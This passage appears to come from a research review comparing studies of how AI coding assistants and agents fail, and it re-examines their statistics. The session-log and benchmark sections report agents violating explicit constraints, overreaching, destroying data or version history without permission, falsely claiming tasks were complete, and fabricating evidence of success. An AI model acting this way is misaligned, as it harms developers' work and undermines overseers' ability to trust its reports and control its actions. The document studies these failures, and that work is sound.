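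The marking matters because reviews, unlike bug reports, contain a lot of praise. Functionality accounts for 32 percent of all mentions, but 64 percent of those mentions are positive. Accurate suggestions are the most popular feature of all, with 39 favorable mentions. Only the dislikes say anything about failures, and there are few of them:

| Complaint | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Unhelpful suggestions | 17 |
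| AI ethics, such as charging for models trained on users' open-source code | 15 |
| Bugs in the extension | 12 |
| Incomplete or redundant suggestions | 8 |
| Heavy use of memory or processor | 7 |

These counts are so small that ethics could easily have come first in another random sample of 361 reviews. Six more labels, including poor awareness of the wider project and poor memory of earlier exchanges, have six complaints each. Buggy suggestions have only four. Hallucinated content has no label of its own and falls under "other", which has three mentions in total.

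Lyu and colleagues note that inexperienced users may lack the skills or motivation to file a GitHub issue and are more likely to leave a review. Of the 15 reviewers who identified themselves as junior developers, 14 called the assistant helpful, while two of the five experienced ones found it of limited value. These numbers are tiny, but the difference could affect how complaints rank. Beginners can easily tell when a suggestion is useless or the editor has become slow, but spotting a subtle logic error takes more experience, so their reviews probably underreport such errors.

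The assistants were also older than those in the two GitHub studies. Of the 32, five offered only line completion, five offered only chat, and 18 offered both. The other four did more specialized jobs, such as code review. The researchers had no separate category for agents. The five complaints that an assistant had messed up existing code come closest to the destructive incidents that Al Hasan and Biswas collected.

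### Why the rankings differ

| | Main readers | Reports selected | First place | Invented APIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The toolmaker | Closed bugs in three agents | Failed requests to services, as a symptom (18.3%) | 22 of 3,864 bugs |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | The toolmaker | Harmful incidents in ordinary use | Instruction violations (40.4%) | 10 of 547 incidents |
| Lyu and colleagues | Other users and the toolmaker | A sample of reviews of 32 extensions | Unhelpful suggestions (17 complaints) | No separate label |

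Ignored instructions make up 3.8 percent of the bugs in Zhang and colleagues' GitHub study and 40.4 percent of the incidents in Al Hasan and Biswas's. Differences between users can't be the main reason, since both studies drew on reports from the same Claude Code tracker. The numbers of reports are closer, at 145 and 221. But Zhang and colleagues included failed logins and terminal glitches in their total, while Al Hasan and Biswas had already removed most such reports. Their 221 instruction violations would be 1.3 percent of all 16,586 issues they started with.

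Reviews are written for people deciding whether to install an extension, who want to know whether it is worth the money and whether it slows down the editor. Few reviewers would describe one faulty function, and the toolmaker couldn't do much with the description anyway. Reviews also tend to sum up weeks of use. A developer who corrects faulty functions every day for a month may file no issues and then write one review saying that the suggestions are not much help, which appears in the catalogue as a single complaint about helpfulness.

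Invented APIs rank low in all three studies, although respondents to Greif's survey named hallucinations and inaccuracies as their top pain point. A call to a function that doesn't exist usually fails the first time the code runs, with an error message that names the function, and the developer can ask the assistant to correct it. Developers may therefore see this often enough to complain about it in a survey but not consider it worth a bug report.

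## What developers object to while working with an agent

When an agent gets something wrong, the developer usually complains to the agent first. Typing "no, only the header" takes a few seconds, and the agent may fix the problem at once. Developers wouldn't file most of these small objections as bug reports, but session logs record them. In a study from May 2026, Tang and colleagues searched for them in 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories.

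### From a complaint to an episode

The logs came from two tools that developers had chosen to install. SpecStory saves conversations with agents as text files, and the researchers collected 14,789 sessions that developers had put in public GitHub repositories. The other 5,785 sessions came from the collection described in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) and were recorded with Entire.io, which mostly logs command-line coding agents. Altogether, 12,231 sessions took place in an IDE and 8,343 on the command line. Private company work is largely missing, and people who like trying new tools are probably overrepresented.

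Tang and colleagues count only breakdowns that the developer visibly objects to, and call each one an episode of misalignment. In at least half of the 517 Codex sessions, the developer sent only one message and so had almost no chance to object.

GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI, read each session as a whole, because an objection in the eighth message may make sense only with an instruction from the third. It described every episode and supported each description with quotations. The researchers shortened the agent's long messages to make the sessions fit, but kept every developer message in full.

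When the researchers read 100 of the records from this first pass, they found that some faulted the agent for behavior the developer hadn't complained about, and others depended on files or actions that the log didn't show. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.4 check each record against the quotations in it. This second pass kept 16,118 of 29,896 records, or 54 percent.

Two people then reviewed 200 of the remaining records and judged 93 percent of them genuine. If that holds for the rest, about 1,100 of the 16,118 episodes are not genuine. The reviewers also read 30 full sessions to see whether the model had missed anything, and gave it an average of 1.77 out of 2 for completeness.

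Two researchers read samples in three rounds to develop a codebook, which GPT-5.4 then used to classify every episode. On 100 episodes that people had also labeled, its labels matched theirs 82 percent of the time on average. Agreement was higher on what went wrong (84 percent) than on why (72 percent) or how much damage resulted (64 percent).

### The seven symptoms

| Symptom | Example | Share of episodes |
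|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | The agent marked tasks as done without the approval the developer had required | 38.33% |
| Misread intent | Asked for pagination, the agent built a page that scrolls endlessly, and the developer couldn't find page two | 26.95% |
| Inaccurate self-reporting | The agent confirmed that all ten parts of a task were complete, and the developer then got an error about a missing database column | 22.58% |
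| Faulty implementation | The agent wrote a test with the wrong expected year, so the test failed | 17.82% |
| Wrong diagnosis | The agent blamed build errors on an outdated cache when they came from the project's own files | 11.56% |
| Overreach | Asked why one slide was in landscape format, the agent changed the format | 10.20% |
| Execution error | The agent joined two commands in a way that the developer's command line didn't accept | 2.87% |

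The remaining 0.34 percent fit none of these.

Most of the objections concern the agent's conduct or its understanding of the request. Code faults fall mainly under faulty implementation, which covers bad logic, misused interfaces and code that doesn't compile. Because the catalogue groups these faults together, it can't show how many developers objected to an invented API.

Constraint violations range from irritating to disastrous. In one of the worst cases, a developer wanted users to be able to log in without a password. The agent made a configuration change that replaced the store of user accounts, and the developer reported that this had destroyed user data. The agent's next change would have deleted the store again. The case is also hard to label. Under the codebook, the category covers only instructions that the developer stated literally, but according to the description of this episode,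 the agent should have inferred the constraint once the data loss was visible. Another reader might have called it a misread intent or a faulty implementation.

The shares add up to about 131 percent because roughly 30 percent of the episodes have more than one symptom. A summary of the study by Tang and colleagues on a blog about Codex overlooks this. It adds the three largest shares and concludes that these symptoms account for nearly 88 percent of all episodes:

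38.33 + 26.95 + 22.58 = 87.86

But 27.56 percent of the episodes with inaccurate self-reporting are also constraint violations, as when an agent says it has met a requirement that it has broken. Those episodes make up 6.2 percent of the total (0.2756 × 22.58), and the sum of 88 percent counts them twice, so the three symptoms can cover at most about 82 percent of episodes. Any overlap between misread intent and the other two would lower the figure further, but not below 57 percent, because there are only about 31 surplus labels per 100 episodes to subtract from the 88.

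The 22.58 percent is a share of episodes, not the chance that an agent misreports its work. It corresponds to about 3,640 episodes, or 18 for every 100 sessions, with some sessions containing several. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), by the Docent team at the AI research lab Transluce, reports severe cases of misrepresented success in around 2 percent of 8,600 sessions. The two results are compatible because Tang and colleagues also count milder episodes, such as a premature "this works now" that the developer disproves a minute later.

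### Editors and command lines

Constraint violations make up 49 percent of the episodes in CLI sessions and 32 percent in IDE sessions, which makes it look as if agents in a command line disobey more often. Per message, they disobey less often. Tang and colleagues found 0.132 episodes per developer message in IDE sessions and 0.051 in CLI sessions. Multiplying each symptom's share by these rates gives an estimate of how often developers objected to it:

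- IDE: 0.3226 × 0.132 ≈ 0.043 constraint violations per message
- CLI: 0.4949 × 0.051 ≈ 0.025 constraint violations per message

The last two columns below give the same calculation for all seven symptoms, per 1,000 messages.

| Symptom | IDE share | CLI share | IDE rate | CLI rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | 32.26% | 49.49% | 43 | 25 |
| Misread intent | 28.39% | 24.31% | 37 | 12 |
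| Inaccurate self-reporting | 20.36% | 26.66% | 27 | 14 |
| Faulty implementation | 22.89% | 8.49% | 30 | 4 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 12.78% | 9.30% | 17 | 5 |
| Overreach | 11.50% | 7.80% | 15 | 4 |
| Execution error | 2.09% | 4.32% | 3 | 2 |

All seven symptoms are less frequent per message in the CLI than in the IDE, including the three with larger shares in the CLI. Faulty code's share is nearly three times as large in the IDE as in the CLI, and its rate per message is about seven times as high.

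These rates are approximate. The two overall rates appear to be averages over sessions, so a session with three messages counts as much as one with sixty, while the shares are calculated across all episodes. If long sessions have a different mix of symptoms from short ones, the true rates will differ somewhat from those in the table. The sevenfold gap is probably too large for this to explain all of it.

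The lower rates don't show that CLI agents are better. Developers tend to give them bigger jobs, so each message covers more work. Developers may also see less of the result. In an editor, they are already reading the file where a wrong line of code appears, but after delegating a whole feature, they may only check whether it seems to work. Some of the sevenfold gap could therefore come from differences in what developers notice.

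The two groups also used different products, often at different times. To check whether the difference in shares came from combining two collections, the researchers compared IDE and CLI sessions within SpecStory alone. Constraint violations still made up a larger share in the CLI (45 percent, against 32 percent in the IDE), and faulty code still made up a smaller share (12 percent, against 23 percent).

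### Causes, damage and repair

| Cause | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Failure to follow a clear instruction | 36.49% |
| Cannot determine | 26.85% |
| Ambiguous or incomplete instruction | 15.36% |
| Acting before gathering enough information | 11.11% |
| Doing more than the developer asked | 9.47% |
| Losing track of earlier context | 4.30% |
| Default habits overriding an instruction | 2.44% |

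The most common cause explains little. GPT-5.4 attributed 74 percent of the constraint violations to the agent not following the instruction, which only restates the violation. Tang and colleagues use this category when the instruction was clear and the log shows no more specific reason. The explanation for overreach is similarly circular, since in 67 percent of those episodes the assigned cause is that the agent did more than the developer asked.

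In 44 percent of the episodes where the agent misread the developer's intent, the request had left something important open. For example, a developer might ask for "pagination" without saying whether there should be page numbers. In 41 percent of the wrong diagnoses, the agent had acted before looking at enough of the project. For faulty code and inaccurate self-reporting, the cause could not be determined about half the time, because a conversation shows that the code failed but often doesn't show what the agent had read or run beforehand.

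Most episodes did no lasting harm. According to the model's labels, the developer lost only effort or trust in 90.50 percent of them. Another 8.44 percent did damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build, and 0.07 percent, or 11 episodes, did damage that was hard to reverse. In most of those 11, the agent acted without permission. One agent rewrote a project's version history and deleted work the developer hadn't saved to it.

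The 90.50 percent figure is uncertain because the model's severity labels matched the human ones in only 64 of the 100 episodes that people checked. If the model put about 90 of those 100 in the "effort or trust" category, as it did in the full data, at most ten of the 36 mismatches can lie outside that category, so people must have labeled at least 26 of the 90 differently. They may have seen real damage in some of those episodes, but in others they may have seen no harm or been unable to tell.

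When damage occurred, it reached further in CLI sessions. About 31 percent of the damage there affected the state of the project, for example through work saved to the wrong branch, and 8 percent affected something outside the project. In IDE sessions, the figures were 13 and 2 percent. The logs contain far more minor failures than Al Hasan and Biswas's collection of issue-tracker incidents, because people mention problems to the agent that they would never report publicly, such as ten wasted minutes.

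Only 9.33 percent of the episodes had a visible resolution. In 91.49 percent of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. In 5.52 percent the developer took over, and in 2.99 percent the agent corrected itself. The study's definition makes a low figure for self-correction almost certain, because a mistake that the agent repairs before the developer objects usually doesn't count. Agents corrected themselves more often after execution errors, in about a fifth of the resolved cases, probably because the command line returns an error message immediately.

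Some of the other 90.67 percent may have been fixed. Developers have a reason to say that a fix failed, but when it works they often move on to the next task without saying so.

Episodes also tended to recur within a repository. After a session with an episode, the next session had a 52 percent chance of having one, compared with 34 percent after a session without any. This may be because some projects are consistently harder, or because some developers complain more readily than others. Execution errors recurred most strongly, which is consistent with uncorrected problems such as an incorrect path.

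### A falling rate and two rising shares

The number of episodes per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. The straight line Tang and colleagues fitted drops by 0.000264 a day, or about 0.12 over the whole period. This probably reflects some improvement in the agents, but the mix of sessions also changed. CLI sessions, which have a lower rate than IDE sessions, came mostly toward the end. Replacing every IDE session with a CLI session would cut the average from 0.132 to 0.051, a drop of 0.081, even if no agent had improved.

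Constraint violations and inaccurate self-reporting rose as shares of all episodes, while the shares for wrong diagnosis, overreach and faulty implementation fell. Episodes fell overall, so the larger shares don't mean that agents now break instructions or misreport their work more often.

The researchers repeated the analysis separately for IDE and CLI sessions. The share of constraint violations rose clearly in both. The share of inaccurate self-reporting also rose in both, but by so little that chance could explain it. Much of the overall rise in inaccurate self-reporting may therefore come from the growing number of CLI sessions, where its share is larger.

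Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward agents for finishing tasks and writing code that passes tests, while following instructions and reporting honestly are harder to measure and therefore to reward. This would explain why broken instructions make up a growing share of developers' objections and code faults a shrinking one. But researchers can't test this idea with the logs, which don't record how the models were trained.

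### Objections after half of all prompts

Baumann and colleagues report far more pushback. In the September 2026 version of SWE-chat, developers pushed back after about 46 percent of their prompts, or 50.2 percent including the times they interrupted the agent. In the first release, from April, the figure for pushback alone was 39 percent. That release supplied most of the CLI sessions in the study by Tang and colleagues, who found only about five episodes per 100 messages in those sessions.

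Much of this nearly eightfold difference comes from the definitions. Baumann and colleagues count a message as pushback if the developer corrects or rejects the agent's work, reports that it failed, or changes direction. Their examples include "on second thought, skip the tests", which a developer might write to an agent that has done nothing wrong. Tang and colleagues told their model to record only episodes that materially impeded the developer's progress, then discarded nearly half of the episodes it recorded.

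The amount of pushback also depends on whether researchers count messages or episodes. A developer who writes three times that the same button is still broken has pushed back three times, but may have had only one episode. Baumann and colleagues used a small, cheap model to identify pushback, and its yes-or-no labels were right in 79 of 100 test cases.

The 46 percent is therefore better read as how often developers steer an agent, and the five per 100 as how often they run into a documented breakdown. A language model rated the success of each session from 0 to 100, and 90 percent of sessions scored 50 or more, so a session can evidently go fairly well even if the developer keeps correcting the agent.

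Pushback was most common, at 74 percent, in two groups of prompts. One was about the visible parts of websites and apps. Developers can see a misplaced button as soon as the page loads, and they may change their minds about a design once they see it. The other group was about debugging version-control data, and most of its prompts came from Entire.io's own repository.

### How much of the code survives

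Baumann and colleagues also measured how much of the agents' code developers kept. They replayed every edit in a session, marked each line the agent wrote, and checked which of those lines remained in the commit, the version the developer saved to the project's history. In the April release, 44.3 percent of the lines remained. By September, the figure was 59.4 percent, so the often-quoted finding that developers keep less than half of what agents write is out of date.

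The agents may have become better, but the collection also grew from 205 repositories to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85 to 69 percent. Developers were also letting agents write more of their code. In April, 59 percent of the agent's lines survived in sessions where it wrote nearly all of the commit, compared with 38 percent where a person also contributed. A shift toward the first kind of session would raise the average survival rate even if the agents' code were no better. The researchers point out that high survival may simply mean that people are checking less.

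The researchers examined 100 deletions and found that in 92 cases the code didn't reappear in the commit in any form, so developers had mostly discarded it rather than moved it. But a developer may discard good code after a change of plan, so not every lost line is a failure. Faulty code, such as the birthday function, could also stay in a project for years.

The worst sessions may be missing from the data. If a developer gives up on the agent's work and commits none of it, the session log doesn't reach the public repository. Baumann and colleagues expect this to make agents look more successful than they are.

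### Objections that nobody types

Tang and colleagues warn that their logs are more likely to miss minor code errors than constraint violations and overreach. Developers have to repeat an instruction to get an agent to obey it, which leaves a record, but they can fix a small mistake in the editor without telling the agent.

Even a modest bias could change the ranking in IDE sessions, where constraint violations appear 1.4 times as often as faulty implementations. If developers are more than 1.4 times as likely to object to a constraint violation as to a faulty implementation, then faulty implementations are actually more common. That seems quite possible in an editor, where fixing a line by hand is often quicker than explaining what is wrong with it. In CLI sessions, the ratio is 5.8, so the bias would have to be much stronger to reverse the order.

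An older experiment, *Should I Give Up Now?* (Tie, Yao and colleagues, 2024), recorded reactions that participants never typed into the chat. The researchers watched 21 students and five professional developers build a web page with ChatGPT, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Participants shared their screens and said what they were thinking. Seventeen of the 26 gave up on ChatGPT or wanted to at some point.

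One professional received an incomplete answer and told the researchers, "This is not a good fix." The professional sent ChatGPT no further messages, paused for more than two minutes and then edited the code by hand. Someone reading only the chat log could not have seen this objection, because the conversation would also have ended there if the answer had been perfect.

The odds that a participant wanted to give up were about 11 times as high with unhelpful answers as with helpful ones. If 10 percent of people wanted to give up after helpful answers, for instance, 55 percent would want to after unhelpful ones. The link is partly a product of the method, because Tie and colleagues classed an answer as unhelpful if the participant removed all its code or started over, and someone who does that is already close to giving up.

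The researchers later repeated the experiment with six professional developers and a newer model, GPT-5.1. The same kinds of failure appeared, but in different proportions. Overcomplicated answers fell from 22 to 2.5 percent, while ignored instructions, which the researchers list among the causes of failure, rose from 10 to 30 percent. The rise in ignored instructions resembles the trend that Tang and colleagues found in their logs, but it is based on 12 cases from six people. Most of the original participants were also students, and professionals may give more precise instructions and notice sooner when a model ignores them.

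## What tests, code analysers and reviewers find in the code

Developers can complain only about faults they notice. To find the others, researchers examine the code. They test it, run static analysis on it, or study what happened when people reviewed it. Each method catches some types of fault much more easily than others, so the three methods could produce different rankings of fault types for the same code.

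Tests, static analysis and reviewers could all miss the birthday function's crash on 29 February. A test catches it only if somebody thought to try that date, and static analysis only if somebody has written a rule about parsing dates without a year. A reviewer has to read the line that parses the date and think of leap years. If the file also imported a module it never used, static analysis would report the harmless import and, without a suitable rule, miss the crash.

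### Ten patterns in code that failed its tests

*Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2024), an early catalogue, is now mostly of historical interest because all three models it covers (CodeGen, PanGu-Coder and Codex) are obsolete. Codex here is the model behind the original GitHub Copilot; OpenAI later reused the name for its agent.

The code came from CoderEval, a benchmark, or fixed set of tasks for comparing models. Each model received the opening line of a function from an open-source project and a short description, and wrote the rest. CoderEval then replaced the original with the model's version and ran tests on it. The researchers left out functions that relied on other parts of the project, since the description gave too little information to write them. From the remaining 1,997 failures, they drew a random sample of 333, balanced across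 the three models.

Two researchers labeled each sample independently and could give it several labels. They agreed at first on 258 of the 333 and settled the rest with a third researcher. The last column of the table is an estimate, explained below.

| Pattern | What the model did | Published share | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | Solved a different problem from the one described | 20.77% | 31% |
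| Missing corner case | Overlooked an unusual input | 15.27% | 23% |
| Hallucinated object | Used something that didn't exist | 9.57% | 14% |
| Silly mistake | Wrote the same code in both branches of a condition, for example | 9.57% | 14% |
| Incomplete generation | Stopped early or wrote nothing | 9.57% | 14% |
| Wrong attribute | Used an attribute that the object lacked | 8.55% | 13% |
| Non-prompted consideration | Added a step nobody had requested | 8.15% | 12% |
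| Prompt-biased code | Solved only the example in the prompt | 6.52% | 10% |
| Syntax error | Broke the grammar of the language | 6.11% | 9% |
| Wrong input type | Passed the wrong kind of data to a function | 5.91% | 9% |

PanGu-Coder produced this example of misinterpretation when the task was to convert a number to a string using a given alphabet:

```python
def int_to_string(number: int, alphabet: str) -> str:
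    return alphabet[number]
```

The function should write a number using the characters of a given alphabet as digits, so with the alphabet "01", 5 should become "101". The model's version instead uses the number as a position in the alphabet and picks the character there. With the ten ordinary digits as the alphabet, it gives the right answer for 7 but crashes on 12.

Codex missed a corner case when it had to check whether a network address refers to the computer the program is running on:

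```python
def is_local(host):
    return host in ['localhost', '127.0.0.1', '::1']
```

The project's original function also accepts the computer's own network name, which Codex's version rejects. Codex's version includes `::1`, the local address in the newer internet protocol IPv6, which the original doesn't list. Tests based on the original would penalize Codex for leaving out the network name but wouldn't detect that the developers left out `::1`.

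Code can also fail tests because it follows a poor description. In one CoderEval task, all three models produced wrong code because of an ambiguous sentence. Missing corner cases made up as much as 72 percent of the faults. Whoever wrote the description is arguably responsible for some of those faults.

### Shares of labels and shares of samples

Tambon and colleagues describe the 20.77 percent for misinterpretation as a share of faulty samples. But the ten percentages add up to 100, even though 38 percent of the samples have more than one label, so they must be shares of labels. The study reports one label for 62.16 percent of the samples, two for 29.13 percent, three for 8.41 percent, and four for a single sample. That gives a total of

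207 × 1 + 97 × 2 + 28 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 489 labels.

The published percentages almost exactly match a total of 491 labels, 102 of them for misinterpretation. The published 20.77 percent is therefore misinterpretation's share of the labels. As a share of the 333 failing samples, it is about 31 percent.

Counting labels also gives more weight to code with several things wrong with it. CodeGen supplied about a third of the samples but 40 percent of the labels, so the combined shares lean toward its mistakes. The three models differed a good deal:

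| Share of each model's labels | CodeGen | PanGu-Coder | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | 22.84% | 24.11% | 15.03% |
| Missing corner case | 5.58% | 19.86% | 23.53% |
| Silly mistake | 14.72% | 4.26% | 7.84% |
| Syntax error | 9.14% | 4.96% | 3.27% |

Codex was the strongest of the three, and its most common fault was missing corner cases. A function that misses only a corner case already handles the ordinary ones, so corner cases can make up a growing share of failures as models improve.

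*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) shows a similar difference between two newer models. Bugs from the small model Qwen-7B were more often type and API mistakes, while those from the larger gpt-oss-20b more often involved edge cases and constraint violations.

A failure type's rank can depend on how finely a codebook divides it. This codebook has no category called incorrect logic, but four of its ten patterns mostly describe code that runs and does the wrong thing: misinterpretation, missing corner cases, unrequested steps and code that solves only the example in the prompt. Together they account for 249 of the 491 labels, or 51 percent. Combined into one category, they would be more than five times as common as hallucinated objects. As published, the largest of the four is only about twice as common.

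### How agents fail their tests

A coding agent can take dozens of steps before anyone tests the result, so researchers can also study where in the run it went wrong. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The runs came from seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each tested with three harnesses. These models are now well behind the best.

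For every failed run, the researchers looked for the error that determined the outcome and labeled its cause. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people reviewed each run and made the final decisions.

| Cause of the decisive error | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Acted on an unverified assumption | 30.7% |
| Lacked knowledge of the field, tool or API | 24.0% |
| Ignored or forgot a stated requirement | 14.9% |
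| Chose a reasonable strategy but carried it out badly | 8.8% |
| Ran into an external obstacle | 8.8% |
| Misread a command's output or an error message | 4.4% |
| Continued despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| Acted before making basic checks | 3.7% |
| Other | 0.6% |

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. Its command to enter the repository's folder failed without an error message, and GPT-5 continued as if it had worked, building the entire site in the wrong folder. The first sign of the error came at step 23, when the version-control program reported that there was no repository there. The website's code may have been good, so a catalogue of code faults might have had no suitable category for this failure.

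Half of the failed runs had gone decisively wrong by step 7, but the median first visible sign came around step 16. In 26 percent of the failed runs, the agent fabricated evidence of success. These runs still failed the tests because Terminal-Bench scores only the final state of the system, not the agent's account of it. Scoring only the final state also leaves out mistakes that the agent corrects in time, which occurred in 71 percent of the successful runs.

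Before labeling, the researchers set aside 1,197 runs that ended abnormally or never finished, mainly because of infrastructure or harness problems. The 8.8 percent for external obstacles is therefore not the share of failures caused by faulty tools.

The harness can also change which failures are most common. In *Pairing Matters*, Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026) gave 100 bug-fixing tasks to three small open-weight models, each with six harnesses. Of 1,100 failed runs, 35.1 percent got stuck or ran out of budget, and 32.9 percent ended with a wrong or incomplete fix. With the model Qwen3-Coder-Next, getting stuck or running out of budget accounted for 95 percent of failures in the SWE-agent harness and 32 percent in the OpenHands harness.

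The order of the labeling rules affected these shares too. Two Claude models assigned each run the first matching category from a list of five, and "wrong or incomplete fix" came last. A patch with bad logic therefore didn't count as a wrong fix if it was also in the wrong file, or if the agent had claimed success without adequate checks. Incorrect logic may have affected more of the runs than the 32.9 percent labeled as wrong or incomplete fixes.

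With stronger models, comparatively few failures come from code that won't build. *BC-Bench* (2026) tested GitHub Copilot with Claude Opus 4.6 on bugs in AL, a specialized language for business software. Of 176 failed attempts, 78 (44.3 percent) changed the right part of the code but fixed it wrongly, and 5.7 percent failed to build. The researchers labeled the 78 wrong fixes by hand and found that in 36 of them the agent had left something out, such as an edge case.

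The newest catalogue, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), covers more recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Its 280 chains of 20 requests each come from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent received each request in a fresh conversation and worked on the code left by the previous requests. After each request, hidden tests checked both the new behavior and everything earlier requests should have established. On average, the ten models finished with every test passing in only 51 percent of attempts.

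A model judge then sorted 4,787 failed requests into 17 categories. For nine of the ten models, the most common cause was breaking existing behavior unrelated to the request. Others were leaving out part of the specification, getting the logic wrong, and writing code that the program never reached. No person checked these labels, and Cuadron and Gupta call them indicative. But the hidden tests independently confirm that breakage is common. Depending on the model, 23 to 43 percent of attempts broke a test that had previously passed.

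This type of failure couldn't have appeared in the catalogue by Tambon and colleagues, because each model wrote a single function and the tests checked only that function. Developers who use agents may also miss it if they try the new feature without rechecking the old ones. Agents typically submitted their work once their own tests passed, but passing those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake.

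### Why style warnings outnumber bugs

Static analysis needs no description of what the code should do, so researchers can apply it to far more code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 302,579 commits in 6,299 popular GitHub repositories. Each commit's record named Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin as a contributor.

The researchers checked each changed file before and after the commit, using ESLint for JavaScript and TypeScript, Pylint for Python, and Semgrep for security. They attributed an issue to the assistant if it appeared only after the commit, on a line the commit had changed. Most of the 484,366 issues were code smells, which are signs that code will be hard to understand or maintain.

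| | Issues | Share of issues | Commits affected | Share of all commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 432,748 | 89.3% | 25,740 | 8.5% |
| Correctness | 28,931 | 6.0% | 1,650 | 0.5% |
| Security | 22,687 | 4.7% | 5,142 | 1.7% |

The assistants' most common issue is overly broad exception handling, where code catches every kind of error instead of only the expected ones. It occurs 41,374 times, followed by unused variables or parameters (28,272), unused arguments (24,357) and undefined variables or references (23,856). Undefined variables or references make up 82 percent of all correctness issues.

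These tools report mostly smells, largely because smells are what they can detect. They can find an argument that a function never uses by analysing the code alone, but detecting that the function calculates the wrong price would require the right price for comparison. The 6.0 percent for correctness therefore consists mostly of undefined names and provides almost no information about incorrect logic.

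How often a fault is found also depends on how many chances it has to occur. Nearly every function has arguments and variables that could go unused. Developers are also likely to notice and fix a crash before they commit the code, but an unused argument causes no trouble and can easily stay.

The shares also depend on which rules the analyser applies. Switching off the five most common smell rules would have raised the correctness share from 6.0 to 8.3 percent without any change to the code.

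A code smell can also cause a silent failure. In ArchiveBox, a program for saving web pages, Claude Code wrote a block that loads a data file and ignores every possible error. The analysis counts this as a maintainability problem, but if the file is damaged, the program carries on without the data and shows no error message.

Of the two smaller categories, correctness has more issues, but security issues appear in three times as many commits. Commits with correctness issues have an average of 17.5 of them, compared with 4.4 for security issues. One missing definition can produce a warning everywhere the name occurs, so a single mistake may be counted many times.

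Two people checked 99 of the 484,366 reported issues and judged 85.9 percent of that sample real. At that rate, about 68,000 of all the reported issues would be false alarms. The check couldn't measure how many faults the tools missed, because the two people looked only at issues the tools had reported. The study's figure of 100 percent recall for the detection method therefore isn't evidence that the tools found every fault.

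AI assistants' commits removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748), so the results do not show that assistants make code messier overall. However, the commits added more correctness and security issues than they removed.

### Why maintainers turn agents down

Maintainers' comments on rejected pull requests can reveal faults that no test or rule covers, but many rejections have little to do with the code. Two studies looked for the main reason for rejection in samples from AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by five coding agents. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) sampled 600 rejected pull requests of all kinds, 562 of which were still accessible. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) sampled 326 that were meant to fix bugs.

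| Main reason | Ehsani and colleagues | Alam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tests, build or deployment | 99 | 76 |
| Incorrect or incomplete code | 34 | 50 |
| *Faulty code, total* | *133 (24%)* | *126 (39%)* |
| Another pull request did the same job | 142 (25%) | 72 (22%) |
| No real review, or closed for inactivity | 228 (41%) | 45 (14%) |
| Other | 59 (10%) | 83 (25%) |

By these counts, faulty code was not the main reason for 76 percent of the rejections in the first study and 61 percent in the second. For example, an agent's correct bug fix may be rejected because somebody else has already fixed the bug.

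The two studies probably differ on inactivity partly because they sampled differently. Ehsani and colleagues made sure every agent was well represented, while Alam and colleagues drew at random from rejected fixes. Nearly all the inactive pull requests in the second sample came from one agent, Devin, so giving Devin more weight would raise the share of inactive pull requests. However, the second study's breakdown by agent may be unreliable, because it lists 108 reasons for 91 Codex pull requests, although each was supposed to have one main reason.

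Even the rejections for faulty code give little detail about the faults. In the first study, 99 of the 133 are labeled as failures of automatic checks, which describes how the maintainers found the problem but not what it was. A crash in the birthday function during a test would get this label, and so would a syntax error or a wrong calculation. Only 19 rejections are labeled "incorrect implementation", but the failed checks may include many more cases of incorrect logic.

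Pull requests that nobody reviewed may also contain faults. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found a visible failure by the agent in 35.7 percent of 353 rejections, a workflow reason in 31.2 percent, and no stated reason in 33.1 percent. The share due to the agent could therefore be from 36 to 69 percent, depending on how many of the unexplained rejections it caused.

The result is different for pull requests with review comments. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes a study in which functional failures were the most common reason these were rejected. This is consistent with the lower figures above, because reviewers who write comments have usually looked at the code, while pull requests without comments include most of those that people ignored or forgot.

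Reviewers also differ in what they look for. *PROBE* (2026) compares bugs that coding agents reported with bugs that maintainers had fixed. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5 percent of the agents' findings but 9.9 percent of the maintainers' fixes. Faulty regular expressions (patterns for searching text) made up 4.7 percent of the findings and 1.9 percent of the fixes. Maintainers may learn of many bugs from users, who are unlikely to report a wrong comparison that has never affected them.

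Replacing human reviewers with models would introduce other distortions. Cuadron and Gupta asked ten models to judge finished implementations, half of which were wrong, and the models were right 53 percent of the time. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong code, so a catalogue of faults based on their verdicts would miss most of them. The three GPT models were stricter, but they rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct code, so a catalogue based on their verdicts would include many faults that didn't exist.

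### Compared with code that people write

None of these shares shows whether agents write worse code than people. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) compares 567 pull requests by agents with 567 by people. Maintainers merged 84 percent of the agents' pull requests and 91 percent of the people's. But technical shortcomings explain only four of the agents' 92 rejections, and only one of those four involved bugs or broken functionality. The agents' lower merge rate is therefore poor evidence that their code is worse.

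In a better-controlled comparison, Cuadron and Gupta gave models the same request on two versions of a project. The agent had written the code for all the earlier requests in one version, and the project's developers had written it in the other. Both versions passed the hidden tests. On average, the models' success rate was only one percentage point lower on the agent's code, and no model did more than 3.6 points worse.

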